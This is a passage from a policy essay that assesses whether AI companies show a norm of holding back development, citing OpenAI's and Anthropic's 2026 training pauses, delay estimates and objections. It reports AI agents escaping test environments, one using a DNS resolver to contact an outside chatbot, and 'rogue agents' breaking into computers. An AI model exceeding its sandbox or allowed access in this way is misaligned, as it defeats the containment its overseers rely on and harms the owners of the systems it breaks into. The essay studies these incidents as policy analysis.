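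Within two weeks, however, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rule binds a company less if the company can change it as soon as it applies, although OpenAI had just learned a good deal about what could go wrong and may have been making the rules stricter. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold, and described delays to parts of the model's development and release while the company tested new protections.

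The September pause followed a smaller failure. An agent working on a search task found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person was reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run, which was a real sacrifice. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the stronger containment under which it had resumed training.

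We would expect all three of OpenAI's pauses even from a company with no norm of forbearance. A developer whose models break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, so it has good reason to stop until it has fixed the fault and then start again, as OpenAI did. The pauses therefore count mainly towards the score for precautions.

Anthropic's record before November looks similar. After its own models had escaped test environments three times, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some training environments and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. By contrast, Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the pretraining delay, in a statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a model,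 in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

This is the best evidence for forbearance and the main reason that conduct scores 1 and not 0, but outsiders cannot yet confirm it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Both points are reasonable, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to settle the question.

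Even if the delay is entirely genuine, it may slow progress very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than the 42-day delay because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, and their ideas go into the model when pretraining begins.

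The 14-day wait could matter more, if Anthropic kept to it. Lifland predicts that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's estimates, Anthropic's wait would provide about a tenth of a year, and the 60-day wait he wants in law would provide about a third.

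Meanwhile, AI progress has sped up. On 22 November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR also estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

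These figures show how little a short pause can do to offset an acceleration. If a company works twice as fast as last year but stops completely for six weeks, it still makes 77 percent more progress than last year, because the other 46 weeks are equivalent to 92 weeks at the old pace. The figures do not prove that nobody held back, since progress might otherwise have been faster still. The pretraining figures also provide little evidence about OpenAI's pause in August, because that pause affected a later stage of training.

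Rivals have mostly not followed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reported that while OpenAI was slowing down in August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the real danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies. Anthropic's freeze came at about the same time as OpenAI's pauses, but Anthropic's own incidents explain it better than OpenAI's example does. No other developer, American or Chinese, appears to have matched the delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November, but only five days have passed, which is too soon to expect one to.

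### Earlier promises

Companies have been making voluntary promises about AI safety since 2023, so there is some record of how well they keep them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration, covering matters such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. It divided each commitment into criteria and gave points for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, with an average of 17 percent and eleven companies scoring zero.

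A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the study measures disclosure as much as conduct. Still, three years after those promises, Amodei gave the need for better security around Anthropic's weights as one of the two main reasons for the company's delay.

None of the 2023 commitments required a company to hold back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, agreed to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This conditional promise of forbearance is the closest the industry has come to adopting the norm in writing.

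*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. Among other gaps, nearly every framework lacked a capability threshold at which the company would pause development. Most of the companies had therefore published a framework, as they had promised, without specifying when they would stop. Astra shows that such a threshold can work, at least until the safeguards are ready.

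### Justifications

OpenAI presented its pauses as prudence. When it announced the first one, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would act if it felt that capabilities were outpacing safety, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for better safeguards because he expected models to improve much faster than before. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Pachocki added in September that laboratories may need to slow down as they automate their research and monitoring becomes less reliable. A company that felt no obligation to anybody would still have these sensible reasons to slow down.

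Altman also said that AI companies would eventually have to work together on common safety standards, and that OpenAI would act by itself until they did, according to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026). He was describing an obligation for the whole industry to share safety standards, so this counts towards precautions.

Amodei comes closer to the language of duty. In September he wrote that it was "incumbent on every frontier AI company" to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. That sentence has the three parts Jurkovich requires of a norm (an actor, an action and an ought), but the action is too vague for anyone to identify a violator. In November he explained the pretraining delay as a way to hold Anthropic to a higher standard. But he called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. That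 is a warning about consequences, and a company that disagreed about the danger would have no reason to heed it.

Many observers doubt that the companies mean what they say. 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”* (2026), from a Chinese financial news agency, called announcements of training pauses the latest fashion among American AI companies for showing off their models' capabilities. 刘 reports a more specific suspicion that a company could blame safety for a delay when a training run had gone badly, and that nobody outside could tell the difference. OpenAI's investors were already disappointed that its revenue had reached only 6.7 billion dollars in the second quarter, when Anthropic's exceeded 11.5 billion.

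Pressure from investors fits either reading. It gives a company a motive to invent a flattering excuse, but it also makes a genuine pause more expensive, and so more convincing. The cost of a pause is better evidence. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it watches, which is a large expense if the aim was only publicity. Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose 15.9 percent on the day that Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks proves little, but investors evidently did not think that Anthropic was giving up its lead.

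The companies that kept going are at least as informative. Violators of an accepted norm usually deny what they are doing or claim an exception. Zuckerberg instead argued publicly that the worry was misplaced.

### Third-party reactions

Governments have reacted this year to AI companies' dangerous products and security lapses. In June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported that in August Sanders threatened action in the Senate over OpenAI's rogue agents. Both reactions support a norm of precaution rather than forbearance. If OpenAI had built the same models but kept them securely contained, neither the administration nor Sanders would have had an incident to respond to.

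Forbearance scores 0 because no critical actor seems to have criticised a company simply for building a more capable model. The objections come from people with no power over the laboratories. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who ought to stop the car but instead offers to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also leads others to race towards superintelligence. Lifland calls Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction, but argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China.

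Many norms begin with such criticism. Campaigners condemned land mines for years before any government that used them did. But for now, a company that builds AI as fast as it can loses no standing with its own government, which might be alarmed if the company slowed down.

### Disputes over validity and application

The main objections to forbearance are below, coded by the distinction between attacking a norm and disputing when it applies.

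| Objection | Who made it | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is a hoax | Trump, September 2026 | Validity: there is nothing to hold back from |
| Guardrails are fine unless they leave America far behind China | Trump, November 2026 | Application: not unless China does |
| The real danger is a few companies controlling AI | Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Validity: holding back makes things worse |
| Pausing is infeasible and undesirable | Amodei, November 2026 | Validity for a ban or a halt; he accepts a slower pace |
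| Slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to learn from | Amodei, September 2026 | Application: not yet, though he now thinks the time has come |
| Pacing requires collective action and help from governments | OpenAI, October 2026 | Application: not us alone |
| No group of countries may obstruct another's AI development | China's government, October 2023 | Validity for imposed restraint; application if everyone holds back equally |

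Two of these codes are debatable. Trump's "hoax" claim works as a challenge to the norm's validity, because anyone who believes it has no reason to accept the norm. But it is a claim about facts, so evidence could in principle change his mind, as the attack on Hugging Face changed Amodei's. China's position could be coded either way, depending on whether Beijing would accept a limit that bound American companies equally.

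Amodei appears twice, and he is also the most influential supporter of slowing down. He rejects one version of the norm and promotes another, so coding him simply as a supporter or an opponent would be inaccurate. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The objections about application may be the greater obstacle. "Not us alone" and "not unless China does" can last indefinitely, because each side can accept the norm in principle while it waits for the other, whereas "not yet" can expire, as it did for Amodei. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann treat disputes over application as mild, but they had in mind norms that people already accepted and followed, whereas an endless dispute here would keep the norm from starting.

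The condition about China matters more the longer the slowdown needs to be. Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it, so Anthropic could delay that long without China's agreement. The year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk would use up the whole lead, unless export controls delayed Chinese developers by as much. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require a deal.
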